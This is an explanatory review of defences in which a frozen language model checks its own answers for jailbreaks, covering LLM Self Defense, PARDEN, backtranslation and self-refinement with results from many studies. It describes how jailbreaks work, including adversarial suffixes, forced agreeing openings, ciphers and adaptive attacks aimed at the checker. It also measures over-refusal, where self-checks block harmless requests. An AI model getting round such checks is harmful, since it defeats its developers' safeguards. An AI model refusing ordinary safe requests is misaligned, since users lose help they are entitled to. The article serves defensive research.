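# Using a language model to check its own outputs for jailbreaks, without fine-tuning

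## What it means for a model to check itself

Most language models that companies offer to the public are trained to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. One family of defences uses the model itself to detect jailbreaks. The model reads a request or an answer and judges whether it is harmful, and ordinary software then releases, withholds or replaces the answer. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, do not change. The appeal is largely practical, since a developer who only rents access to a model and cannot retrain it can still prompt it to make this check.

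### How a model writes, and what a jailbreak does

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes the user's request and the answer so far, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes this probability as P(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the request and y_<t is all the answer tokens before position t. The loop never goes back to change a token, and every later token depends on the ones already in the text.

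A model trained only to predict text will comply with harmful requests fairly readily, so developers train it further on examples of refusals and on ratings of its answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the safety-trained version to none. The two versions' predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. The safety-trained version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When the base version's answers were started with similar refusal phrases, its rate of harmful answers fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Much of what safety training had added to these 2023-era models was a habit of beginning with a refusal.

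In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) studied a harmless version of a jailbreak. They fine-tuned three small models never to write the word "purple". Asked what colour red and blue make, one trained model replied that it lies somewhere between the two. The best-trained versions avoided the word every time on ordinary questions like this. The researchers then appended an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimised by a search program, and the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. The questions and the models' weights were unchanged, so the suffix alone caused the failures.

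Why this happens is only partly clear. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the leading hypothesis is that training a model to be helpful can conflict with training it to be harmless, and that refusal training covers only some of the forms a request can take, while the model's general knowledge covers many more.

In the purple case, a filter that searches the finished answer for the forbidden word stops every breach, whatever the input looked like. But nobody can write a string search for harm. Kim and colleagues therefore split a defence into a definition of what is unsafe and a mechanism that enforces it. A self-check can use the same mechanism as the output filter, but it leaves the definition to a language model's judgment, which may be wrong and which an attacker may try to mislead.

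### Where the check sits, and what it sees

The generator is the model, or copy of a model, that writes the answer, and the checker is the one that judges a request or an answer. If both have the same weights, the check is a self-check.

A check on the request runs before the generator starts or, as in *SelfDefend* (2024), alongside it. It saves computation, since the software can drop a harmful request before generating an answer, but the checker has to infer from the request what the answer would contain, and it reads the exact words the attacker chose. A check during generation reads the unfinished answer at intervals and can stop it, or back up and try another continuation. Researchers use the term "inference-time self-alignment" when a frozen model's own judgments steer its output toward stated aims while it generates. A check on the finished answer has the most information, but it wastes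 the computation spent on answers it rejects. It also makes the user wait, because the software can't safely show any of the answer until the check finishes.

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, tested checkers that read only the request, only the answer, or both. They suggest that a checker that reads only the answer may be harder to attack, because it never receives the user's text. Reading both gives a checker the most context but takes the most compute.

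It also matters whether the checker works in the existing conversation or a new one. The simplest method is to ask the model, at the end of the existing conversation, whether its last answer was harmful. The model then computes its verdict from the whole conversation, including the jailbreak. The software can instead open a new conversation, where the checker sees only what the defence shows it. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) did this with a second instance of the same model.

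A different model can also do the judging, though this is no longer a self-check. The checker can be an ordinary chat model or one built only to judge. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained a guard model on 127,000 samples with written-out reasoning. They report that its 8-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o, a much more general model from OpenAI, by 5.74% on average in F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. But special training does not always help. When Brown and colleagues tested answers produced using adversarial suffixes, Llama-Guard2, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for moderation, did significantly worse than plain Llama 3. The stronger argument for using a different model is probably that it makes different mistakes. If the generator and checker share weights, an attacker who learns what misleads one also learns something about the other.

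Some training methods also use a model's assessment of its own text, but they use it to change the weights. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model criticises its answers against a short list of written principles and revises them. Developers at Anthropic fine-tune a model on the revisions, then use a model's choices between pairs of answers to train the reward signal for reinforcement learning. The finished model answers directly, with no critique step at run time. *SELF-GUARD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) looks more like a self-check, since the model ends every answer with a tag that marks it as harmful or harmless, and a few lines of code act on the tag. But the model is trained to do this. The earlier version of the paper, *Self-Guard* (2023), describes one round of fine-tuning on what the tags mean and another on adding them after every answer, because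 an instruction alone seemed too easy for a jailbreak to override. A frozen model has to rely on instructions and on how the software arranges its calls.

### Why a self-check might work

There are reasons to expect a model to flag harmful text it has just written, though this sounds odd. Each reason is a hypothesis that experiments can test.

Judging a text may be easier for a model than refusing to write it, because a refusal has to come within the first few tokens, before any answer exists, while a judgment takes one word about a text the model can already read. Some evidence from models' internal activations fits this idea. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in three open models, and certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact.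 Asking the model directly about harm might then draw out a judgment that never affected its answer. However, two of the three attacks that Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined in *HARC* also suppressed the harmfulness signal on the request. The signal returned while the model was writing, strongly for one attack, though too late to redirect the answer, and only moderately for the other. If that pattern is general, a check on the answer can use a stronger harmfulness signal than a check on the request. The hypothesis is that a frozen model, when asked, flags most of the harmful text that a jailbreak can get it to write.

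A model that has begun to comply with a harmful request tends to continue. When Qi and colleagues made safety-trained models continue from the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues noticed that a jailbroken model occasionally completes a harmful answer and then adds a warning. They infer that some sign of the harm was present throughout, but that the tendency to continue fluently outweighed it. Asking a separate question interrupts the answer, and even a slight interruption may help. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harm in a half-written answer is much easier to detect from the model's internal state at a newly inserted marker for the start of the assistant's turn than at the answer's latest word. The hypothesis is therefore that a check made outside the answer catches harm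 that the generator would have continued writing. The amount of harm left to catch depends on the generator's training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a newer training method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one at positions 20 to 100 of the answer, and models trained this way may well stop themselves more often.

A check run in a fresh context can leave out the attacking text. If the jailbreak is in the request and the checker reads only the answer, the checker never sees the jailbreak unless the generator copies it into the answer. The hypothesis is that most jailbreaks therefore won't work on the checker. The drawback is that the request often shows what an answer is for. For example, a checker can't judge the reply "yes, and the second one works faster" without seeing the request.

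### Four rates and a product

Tests of these hypotheses report their results as rates, and papers do not always keep the rates apart. Suppose a checker reads 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts (the numbers are invented):

| | Checker flags the text | Checker lets the text pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless text | 5 | 95 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful texts that the checker flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 5%. Both describe the checker alone. For the whole system, the rows of the table would instead hold requests, and the columns what the user finally receives. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that lead to a harmful answer reaching the user, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system fully or partly refuses. These rates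 can differ a good deal from the checker's. If the generator refuses 4% of harmless requests and the checker flags 5% of the answers to the rest, users see refusals for 8.8% of harmless requests.

Papers also count successful attacks differently. Brown and colleagues count an output as harmful if it contains no refusal words, whereas Qi and colleagues use GPT-4 to judge the content. This choice can greatly change the measured success rate. Most of the apparent failures in *Self-Guard* were harmless answers to harmful questions, such as advice on empathy and active listening in reply to a question about promoting intolerant views.

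With a checker in place, an attack has to get past two obstacles. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, define success in just this way: the guardrail lets the text through and the generator has still produced something harmful. As a probability over harmful requests,

P(breach) = P(generator complies) × P(checker misses, given that the generator complied).

Here, "complies" means that the generator produces the harmful content. The equation always holds, with no assumption of independence. Errors arise when someone uses a miss rate measured on ordinary harmful text as the second factor.

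An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose that of 1,000 harmful requests, 900 are in plain words and 100 are disguised. The generator complies with 10 of the plain requests and 90 of the disguised ones, so the first factor is 10%. An earlier test on plainly harmful text found that the checker misses 2%, so the product is 0.2%, or 2 breaches. But if the disguise carries over into the answers and the checker misses half of the disguised ones, it lets through 45 of those and almost none of the 10 plain ones, for a breach rate of 4.5%. The 2% figure was correct for plainly harmful text, but such text makes up only a tenth of what the checker has to judge, because the generator already refused nearly all the plain requests. Shared weights could make this worse if the checker tends to miss what the generator missed.

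Brown and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting how often attacks succeed against the generator and checker together. Even this joint rate holds only for the attacks tested. A static attack is prepared without regard to the defence being tested, whereas the designer of an adaptive attack knows the defence and can search for inputs that are likely both to jailbreak the generator and to get past the checker. Kim and colleagues treat a defence's success against any single attack as an upper bound on its real strength, because a defence is meant to withstand all attacks.

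## A second copy reads the finished answer (LLM Self Defense)

In the simplest self-check, the generator finishes its answer and a second copy of the model then judges whether the answer is harmful. Phute and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as LLM Self Defense and reported that it reduced attack success to "virtually 0". Other researchers have since used it as a standard comparison for newer defences, often under the name self-examination, and most of their results are much less favourable.

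### One question about one text

The software first passes the user's request to the generator and collects the complete answer. It then copies the answer into a fixed prompt that asks whether the text contains harmful content and tells the checker to reply "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful". The software sends this prompt to the checker in a fresh context. It releases the answer if the checker replies no and blocks it if the checker replies yes, in which case the user might see a stock refusal instead.

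The checker does not see the user's request. That keeps most jailbreaks away from it, but it can also cause false alarms. If a history teacher asks for a translation of a hateful pamphlet, the checker reads only the translation and may flag it as harmful.

The prompt contains no definition of harm, list of forbidden subjects or examples, so the method relies entirely on what the model learned in training about the word "harmful". This makes it easy to apply to any model that can follow instructions, though the word's meaning may be quite different from one model to another. Phute and colleagues suggested adding concrete examples of harm, or having the model summarise the answer before judging it, but left both ideas for later work.

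### The 2023 experiment

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, and Llama 2 7B. They collected 50 harmful and 50 benign answers from each. They got the harmful answers by altering requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. Their attacks on Llama 2 pushed the model to begin its answer by agreeing, while those on GPT-3.5 mostly presented the request as hypothetical or fictional. Each model then judged its own answers and the other model's, once with the question before the text and once with it after.

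| Checker | Answers written by | Position of question | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | before | 98.0% | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | after | 99.0% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | before | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | after | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | before | 77.0% | 96% | 42% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | after | 94.6% | 98% | 9% |
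| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | before | 60.0% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | after | 81.8% | 100% | 38% |

The true positive rate is high in every row. Nearly all the variation is in false positives, and all the false positives come from Llama 2. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged even its answer to a request for steps to open a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end cut its false positive rate on its own answers from 42% to 9%.

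Phute and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which a model that expects to find harm becomes too cautious. This is plausible because a language model's internal state for each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the question can affect how the model processes each word of the answer only if it comes first. However, the experiment did not test this explanation, and GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms in either order. The effect of question order is therefore established only for one small model from 2023, and a developer using another model would have to measure both orders.

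Even with the question at the end, Llama 2 flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers, about four times the rate for its own. The cause might be GPT-3.5's writing style or the subjects of its answers, and the experiment can't separate the two. A false positive rate measured on one model's text may therefore be badly wrong for another's. The table also shows no sign that a model has an advantage in judging its own text for harm. GPT-3.5 made no errors when judging Llama 2's answers, while Llama 2 made some on the same answers.

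### How much "virtually 0" covers

The claim about attack success comes from the true positive rate. If the checker catches 98% of harmful answers, 2% reach the user. That 2% is the second factor in the product given earlier, the chance that the checker misses a harmful answer once the generator has complied. Its measured value depends on which harmful answers the researchers tested.

The researchers chose the Llama 2 answers by hand. Under one of the attacks, Llama 2 often sounded compliant without writing anything harmful, so they picked answers that were explicitly harmful. This was reasonable because testing a harm filter requires harmful text, but it probably left out the vague, partial and disguised answers that a checker would find hardest. The 98% therefore measures how well the models recognised obvious harm.

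They also sorted the verdicts by hand, because Llama 2 sometimes ignored the instruction to answer in one of two set phrases. A filter in real use has no one to read its verdicts, so the developer must decide how the software handles a reply that fits neither phrase, choosing between more false alarms and more misses. Some verdicts also seem to be missing from the results. An accuracy of 94.6% is impossible with 100 verdicts, and a false alarm rate of 9% is impossible with 50 harmless answers. Correct verdicts on 49 of 50 harmful answers and 39 of 43 harmless ones would reproduce all three of Llama 2's figures, so the researchers may have left out seven replies that they couldn't classify. To prevent such replies, they proposed raising the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens so far that the model always produces one of them.

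Phute and colleagues write that the defence worked equally well whatever the attack, but they tested only two general types of attack, each on a different model. They also tried to reproduce the best-known gradient-based attack, which searches for adversarial suffixes like those used against the "purple" models, but gave up because their search never converged. Brown and colleagues, who did test suffixes, point out that the earlier study lacked a thorough evaluation on attacked inputs across as many models as their own. Phute and colleagues also did not try any attack aimed at the checker itself.

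The sample is also small. For a model that catches 49 of 50 harmful answers, or 98%, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 90% to 99.6%. That interval accounts for chance in drawing 50 answers of the same hand-picked kind, but not for the possibility that real attacks produce other kinds of answers. By the same method, GPT-3.5's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%, even though it raised no false alarms on 50 harmless texts.

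### When harmful answers are rare

Half of the answers in the experiment were harmful. In a public chat service the share would be far smaller, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose that a service produces 100,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful (invented numbers), and that its checker has Llama 2's better rates, 98% true positives and 9% false positives:

| | Checker flags | Checker releases |
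|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 98 | 2 |
| 99,900 harmless answers | 8,991 | 90,909 |

The checker flags 9,089 answers, and 98 of those flags are right, or about 1%. In general, if b is the share of answers that are harmful, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

The same checker's flags would be right 92% of the time with b at one half, as in the experiment, but they are nearly always wrong with b at one in a thousand.

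For half of the flags to be right in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Even if the checker raised no false alarms, a researcher would have to test it on roughly 3,000 harmless answers, far more than fifty, to be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below 0.1%.

How much the errors matter depends on what the developer does with flagged answers. If the software blocks them all, as in the basic method, 9% of harmless answers never reach the user, which would irritate most people. If employees review them, they read 9,089 answers to find 98 harmful ones. The checker would be more useful as a first stage that sends flagged answers to a slower, more accurate check. It would clear about 91% of the traffic and send 98 of the 100 harmful answers to the second check.

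### Later tests of the method

Researchers have kept testing self-checks on newer models. Most recently, in September 2026, Wang and colleagues included one in a comparison of jailbreak defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The results that differ most from the 2023 figures are in *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used self-examination as a baseline for its own defence based on a model's internal activations. Five open models checked their own output with the question from the 2023 paper. The test covered nine jailbreak attacks, with an equal number of harmless prompts for each.

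| Model | Average attack success with no defence | Share of jailbreak prompts flagged, range over nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 32–56% |
| Vicuna 7B | 69% | 0–1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 24–36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 11–19% |

The paper labels the last column "accuracy", but it appears to be the share of jailbreak prompts caught. Vicuna's scores there are close to zero, while even a checker that always answered "no" would have an overall accuracy of 50%, because it would be right about the harmless half.

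These figures probably make the method look worse than it is. When a jailbreak fails, the generator writes a refusal. A checker that calls the refusal harmless is correct, but the test seems to count this as a miss. The success rates without the defense can be used to correct for this. Mistral flagged 44% of jailbreak prompts on average, while attacks on it succeeded 77% of the time. Even if every flag fell on a successful jailbreak, Mistral caught only about 58% of them. The same calculation gives about 30% for Llama 3. The correction is approximate because Zhang and colleagues measured the success rates on a smaller set of prompts, but both results are far below 98%. It makes little difference for the two Vicuna models, because most attacks on them succeeded and the checker flagged almost nothing.

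Both studies tested Llama 2 7B. Its F1 scores in the 2025 test imply that it flagged roughly half of the harmless answers and a smaller share of the jailbreak prompts, so its verdicts were of no use. The false alarms are consistent with the 2023 results, where Llama 2 had a false positive rate of 42% when the question came before the text, as it did in the 2025 prompt. But that order can't explain the misses, because Llama 2 caught 96% of harmful answers with the question first in 2023.

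Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models are too weak to understand the question. That may be true of Vicuna, but size can't be the whole reason. Vicuna 13B, the largest model in the test, flagged nothing, while Llama 2 7B, which other developers turned into Vicuna 7B, flagged about 30%. The way verdicts were read might also matter. If software looked for the exact phrase "Yes, this is harmful", a model that expressed the same judgment in other words would have scored zero. Researchers testing a rival to their own system also have little reason to adjust the rival's prompt for each model. But a developer who copied the 2023 prompt into a product without testing it would run into the same problems.

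In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (February 2026) tested five defences on six small open models, with 74 adversarial prompts for each combination. Self-examination did best on every model, which seems at first to restore the method's reputation. With this defence, attacks never succeeded against Qwen3 4B or DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, and succeeded about 9.5% of the time against Llama 3.2 1B.

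A defence had little room to improve results on these three models. In a separate run with no defence, attacks succeeded on 0, 1 and 7 of 73 prompts respectively, and Qwen3 4B did not complete a single answer. The prompts in the defended run were longer and more elaborate, so the two runs aren't directly comparable, and too few attacks succeeded without a defence to show a large improvement anyway. The comparison with other defences on the same prompts is better evidence, and there self-examination let through less than half as many attacks as an input filter.

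The defence also differed from the 2023 method in ways that should make it stronger. Jaiswal and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, as the checker for every generator, so most generators were checked by a different model. They also gave the checker the user's request and a written safety policy along with the answer. They warn that a model judging its own output might rationalise what it wrote. Their result supports checking finished answers, but it has little bearing on whether a small model can check its own. They tested only adversarial prompts, so there is no false positive rate to compare with the success rates.

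The best evidence on false alarms comes from *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026). The study ran self-examination on six open models and used GPT-4o-mini to label each response as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Some prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Others were ordinary questions from a public collection of conversations. Each cell below gives the rate without the self-check, then with it.

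| Model | Unsafe requests accepted | Alarming but safe requests fully refused | Ordinary requests fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% → 16.0% | 6.8% → 13.2% | 1.6% → 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% → 12.0% | 6.4% → 8.0% | 2.8% → 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% → 7.5% | 4.8% → 19.2% | 1.6% → 5.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% → 25.6% | 0.4% → 4.8% | 2.0% → 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.5% → 25.5% | 0.8% → 10.0% | 2.8% → 5.9% |
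| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% → 14.0% | 8.0% → 21.6% | 1.6% → 3.2% |

The self-check barely changed how often the models accepted unsafe requests. It did best on Phi-3.5-mini, where it removed about a fifth of the acceptances. Part of the reason may be that these were plain requests with no jailbreak. If a model answers such a request because it fails to recognize it as harmful, a second copy with the same weights will probably miss the harm in the answer too. The measure also counts any answer that isn't a refusal as an acceptance, so some accepted requests may have produced harmless text that the checker correctly released.

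Refusals of safe requests rose on all six models. Llama 3.1 8B fully refused about one in twenty requests that sound alarming but are safe without the method, and nearly one in five with it. Performance on other tasks hardly fell, as expected, since the method either releases an answer unchanged or blocks it. Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.5 percentage points on a test of following instructions and less than two on each of four tests of mathematics, health and law.

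The ordinary questions give a more realistic false positive rate for the base-rate example than Llama 2's 9%. With the self-check on, full refusals of these questions rose by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. If one answer in a thousand is again harmful, and the checker catches 98% of harmful answers as in the 2023 experiment, between 3% and 6% of its flags would be right. That share would be lower if the checker caught fewer harmful answers.

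## Repeating, reconstructing and rewriting the answer

Safety training teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests, but it includes few or no examples of labelling a text harmful or harmless. The yes-or-no check is therefore an unfamiliar task, which may be one reason its results vary so much between models. Three defences from 2024 give the model a different task after it writes an answer. One has it repeat the answer, another has it respond to a guess at the request behind the answer, and the third has it criticise and rewrite the answer.

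### Repeating the answer (PARDEN)

*PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) has a model repeat its own answer and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of harm. A prompt in a fresh context lists four short harmless texts, then the answer, followed by an instruction to "safely repeat" all five in order. The four harmless texts appear again after the instruction, as if the model had already repeated them, so it continues with the answer. The model repeats a harmless answer almost word for word but tends to refuse to repeat a harmful one, with a reply such as "I cannot safely repeat the 'e' option".

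Models make small slips when they copy, so the software can't demand an exact match. It uses BLEU, a score that researchers developed to compare machine translations with human ones:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the repeat that also occur in the original, wₙ is the weight given to runs of that length, and BP is a penalty for a repeat that is too short. BLEU usually counts runs of one to four words and weights them equally. If the repeat changes one word in the middle of a ten-word answer, 9 of 10 single words match, as do 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 runs of four, which gives a score of 0.66. The same change in a hundred-word answer gives 0.97. A threshold that suits long answers could therefore flag a short one for a single changed word.

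The software flags an answer if its score falls below a threshold t. Raising t catches more harmful answers but also causes more false alarms. In the main experiment, harmless answers scored 0.946 on average and harmful ones 0.435. An average of 0.435 is surprisingly high, since a refusal shares hardly any four-word runs with the text it refuses. The software may have compared runs of characters instead of words. If so, a developer who used word-based BLEU would need a different threshold.

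The model reads the whole answer but doesn't have to repeat all of it. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the score separates harmful from harmless answers using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was 0.944 when the model repeated only five tokens and 0.960 with sixty. It fell slightly, to 0.955, when the model repeated everything, because copying errors accumulate. Five tokens are nearly enough because a refusal is recognizable from its first words, as Qi and colleagues found for Llama 2. A jailbreak works by getting the model to begin its answer without refusing. PARDEN makes the model begin a reply again, without showing it the jailbreak.

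The researchers collected answers to 552 harmless instructions and picked out by hand 484 harmful answers from Llama 2 7B and 539 from Anthropic's Claude 2.1. The harmful answers included replies to harmful requests as well as insults and threats. Most came from attacks that make the model begin by agreeing, because attacks with adversarial suffixes had produced only 60 jailbreaks from 520 requests. The researchers compared their method with the question from LLM Self Defense. For Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, they turned the reply to that question into a graded score by comparing how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no", then set both methods to catch 90% of harmful texts. Claude returned only its reply, so the question has just one pair of rates for that model.

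| Model checking its own answers | Harmful texts | Yes-or-no question: true / false positive rate | Repetition: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | answers to harmful requests | 90% / 24.8% | 90% / 2.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | insults and threats | 90% / 1.8% | 90% / 0.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | insults and threats | 69.2% / 2.7% | 90% / 1.1% |
| Mistral 7B | answers to harmful requests | 90% / 94.8% | 90% / 100% |
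| Mistral 7B | insults and threats | 90% / 85.0% | 90% / 100% |

The improvement in the first row is large. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, about 4% of the answers flagged by repetition would be harmful, compared with 0.4% of those flagged by the question. Llama 2 and Claude also checked text written by other models, and repetition did better in nine of the ten combinations with one of them as checker. The exception was Claude reading Llama 2's answers to harmful requests, where repetition raised the false positive rate from 1.09% to 1.27%. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same texts they used for the test. A developer would have to fix a threshold in advance, and might catch more or less than 90% of new harmful answers.

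Zhang and colleagues explain the result by "domain shift": a question about harm takes the model away from the format of its safety training, while a request to repeat something does not. This is almost the reverse of the earlier argument that judging a text may be easier for a model than refusing to write it. Some evidence supports their explanation. Repetition was useless when the checker was Mistral, which had little safety training and wrote harmful text whenever asked. Claude once read a series of violent threats and replied that it lacked the context to judge them, yet refused to repeat them. But repetition also came with four worked examples that the yes-or-no question lacked. Without them, its AUC fell to about 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the question, so changing the task probably brought a fairly small gain by itself.

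The harmful answers that PARDEN missed were mostly harmless when read alone. For example, Llama 2 wrote a glowing product review in response to a request for a review that manipulates ratings, and then repeated it instead of refusing. Only 4 of 520 cases were like this. The researchers considered checking the request as well, but if each check has a false positive rate of b and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 2b − b², or nearly double. They also argue that a user could lie and ask for an honest review.

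False alarms may be a bigger problem. Models copy gibberish poorly, so a harmless answer that contains a list of random passwords, for example, could score below the threshold. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences inside an AI agent. In that test, which a later section covers, PARDEN stopped most attacks on Llama 3.1 8B but considerably increased refusals and reduced usefulness.

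### Guessing the request (backtranslation)

Suppose a user writes that her grandmother turns eighty on Sunday and loves lemons, and asks what to bake. The generator answers with a recipe for lemon cake. The software gives only the recipe to a language model, with an instruction to infer the request behind it. The model outputs "Create a lemon cake recipe," which the software sends to the generator as a new request. The generator starts to write a recipe instead of refusing, so the software discards the second recipe and gives the user the first. If the generator had refused the inferred request, the user would have received a stock refusal.

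Guessing the request from the answer is meant to remove the disguise from a harmful request, since an attacker controls the original wording but can influence the guess only indirectly. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that got GPT-3.5 to write a plan for stealing from a charity. A model that saw only the plan guessed that the request was "Steal from a high-value target", which GPT-3.5 refused.

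If several requests could have led to the answer, the prompt tells the guessing model to give the most harmful one. This makes harm easier to detect, but it can also cast suspicion on harmless answers. An explanation of how door locks work might answer a question from a hobbyist or from a burglar. To limit refusals caused by bad guesses, the software calculates how well the guess S′ accounts for the original answer O:

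l = (1/N) Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

This is the average log-probability that the generator would give the first N tokens of the answer if the guess were its request. Wang and colleagues used 150 tokens and a threshold of −2, or a typical probability of about 14% per token. If the average is below the threshold, the software ignores the guess and releases the answer. GPT-4 rated the quality of Vicuna 13B's answers to ordinary requests at 6.34 out of 10 with this filter, 6.11 with the defence but no filter, and 6.80 with no defence. The researchers did not use the filter on GPT-3.5, whose token probabilities they could not see.

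The filter releases an answer whenever its check is inconclusive, which creates a weakness. If a jailbreak makes the generator write a harmful answer in cipher, a plain guess at the request will probably fit the answer badly, and the filter will release it. The researchers name ciphers as a likely cause of failure because the guessing model may not be able to read them.

The software recognises refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "unethical" and "illegal" anywhere in a response. Under this crude test, a history answer that says selling alcohol was illegal in the United States in the 1920s would count as a refusal. The software also applies the test to the original answer, so it would replace the history answer with a stock refusal before any guessing took place.

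The experiment used 50 harmful requests and several automated attacks. GCG searches for adversarial suffixes, AutoDAN searches for readable jailbreaks, PAIR revises a request based on the model's replies, and PAP uses persuasion. Each cell gives the attack success rate without the defence, then with it.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 92% → 2% |
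| AutoDAN | 36% → 2% | 60% → 2% | 96% → 4% |
| PAIR, run on the undefended model | 64% → 12% | 36% → 2% | 92% → 6% |
| PAIR, run on the defended model | 64% → 24% | 36% → 6% | 92% → 44% |
| PAP | 92% → 30% | not tested | not tested |

For every attack except PAP, GPT-4 rated harm from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. A 9 counted as a success for the defence, so these attack success rates are probably too low. Vicuna guessed the prompts for all three generators, so only the Vicuna column shows a model checking itself, though the choice of guessing model made little difference. The generator makes the important judgment when it refuses the guessed prompt or starts to answer it.

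PAIR succeeds much more often when it receives replies from the defended system. On Vicuna, it succeeded with 22 of the 50 requests this way, compared with 3 when it prepared its requests on the undefended model. Vicuna's developers did not train it particularly for safety, so it may comply with some harmful requests even when they are in plain words, in which case a correct guess doesn't help. The researchers did not run GCG or AutoDAN against the defended system, because both attacks need the probability of a chosen answer and a system with several stages has no obvious way to provide it. The very low rates in the first two rows therefore apply only to static attacks.

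Backtranslation about doubled the time per ordinary request on Vicuna, from 42 to 87 seconds. Most of the added time is avoidable because the software only needs to check whether the generator's second response is a refusal. Stopping that response after 20 tokens cut the time to 50 seconds and raised the success rate of GCG only from 2% to 4%.

Two years later, Zhao and colleagues used backtranslation as a baseline for their own defence. Across seven attacks, backtranslation reduced the average attack success rate from 69% to 14.5% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 88% to 25% on Mistral 7B, though one attack on Mistral still succeeded 41% of the time. With backtranslation, Qwen refused 37 of the 250 safe requests in XSTest that sound alarming, and Mistral refused 57.

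In the same test, attacks got past the yes-or-no check 20% of the time on Qwen and 6% on Mistral. This simpler method did slightly worse than backtranslation on Qwen but far better on Mistral, which Zhao and colleagues describe as weakly aligned. That would make sense if Mistral can recognise harm that it would not refuse to produce, because backtranslation detects harm only through refusals. But the yes-or-no check did much worse on Mistral in tests that Zhang, Zhai and colleagues published in 2025, so the ranking may depend heavily on how researchers set up the check.

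Backtranslation also helped when harmful requests were not disguised. With Mistral, it cut the share of AdvBench's plain harmful requests that led to a harmful answer from 56% to 9%. Perhaps the guessed request states the harm more bluntly than the original did, since it is supposed to be the most harmful reading of the answer.

### Criticising and rewriting the answer (self-refinement)

PARDEN and backtranslation both depend on a habit of refusing, which many open models lack. Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, looked for a defence that would also work on such models, and had them revise their harmful answers. The procedure is a loop:

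1. The generator answers the request.
2. A separate model scores the answer for harm. If the score is zero or lower, the software releases the answer.
3. If the score is positive, the generator receives the request and its answer and writes a paragraph on what is harmful in the answer.
4. The generator receives the request, the answer and the criticism and writes a new answer. The software returns to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

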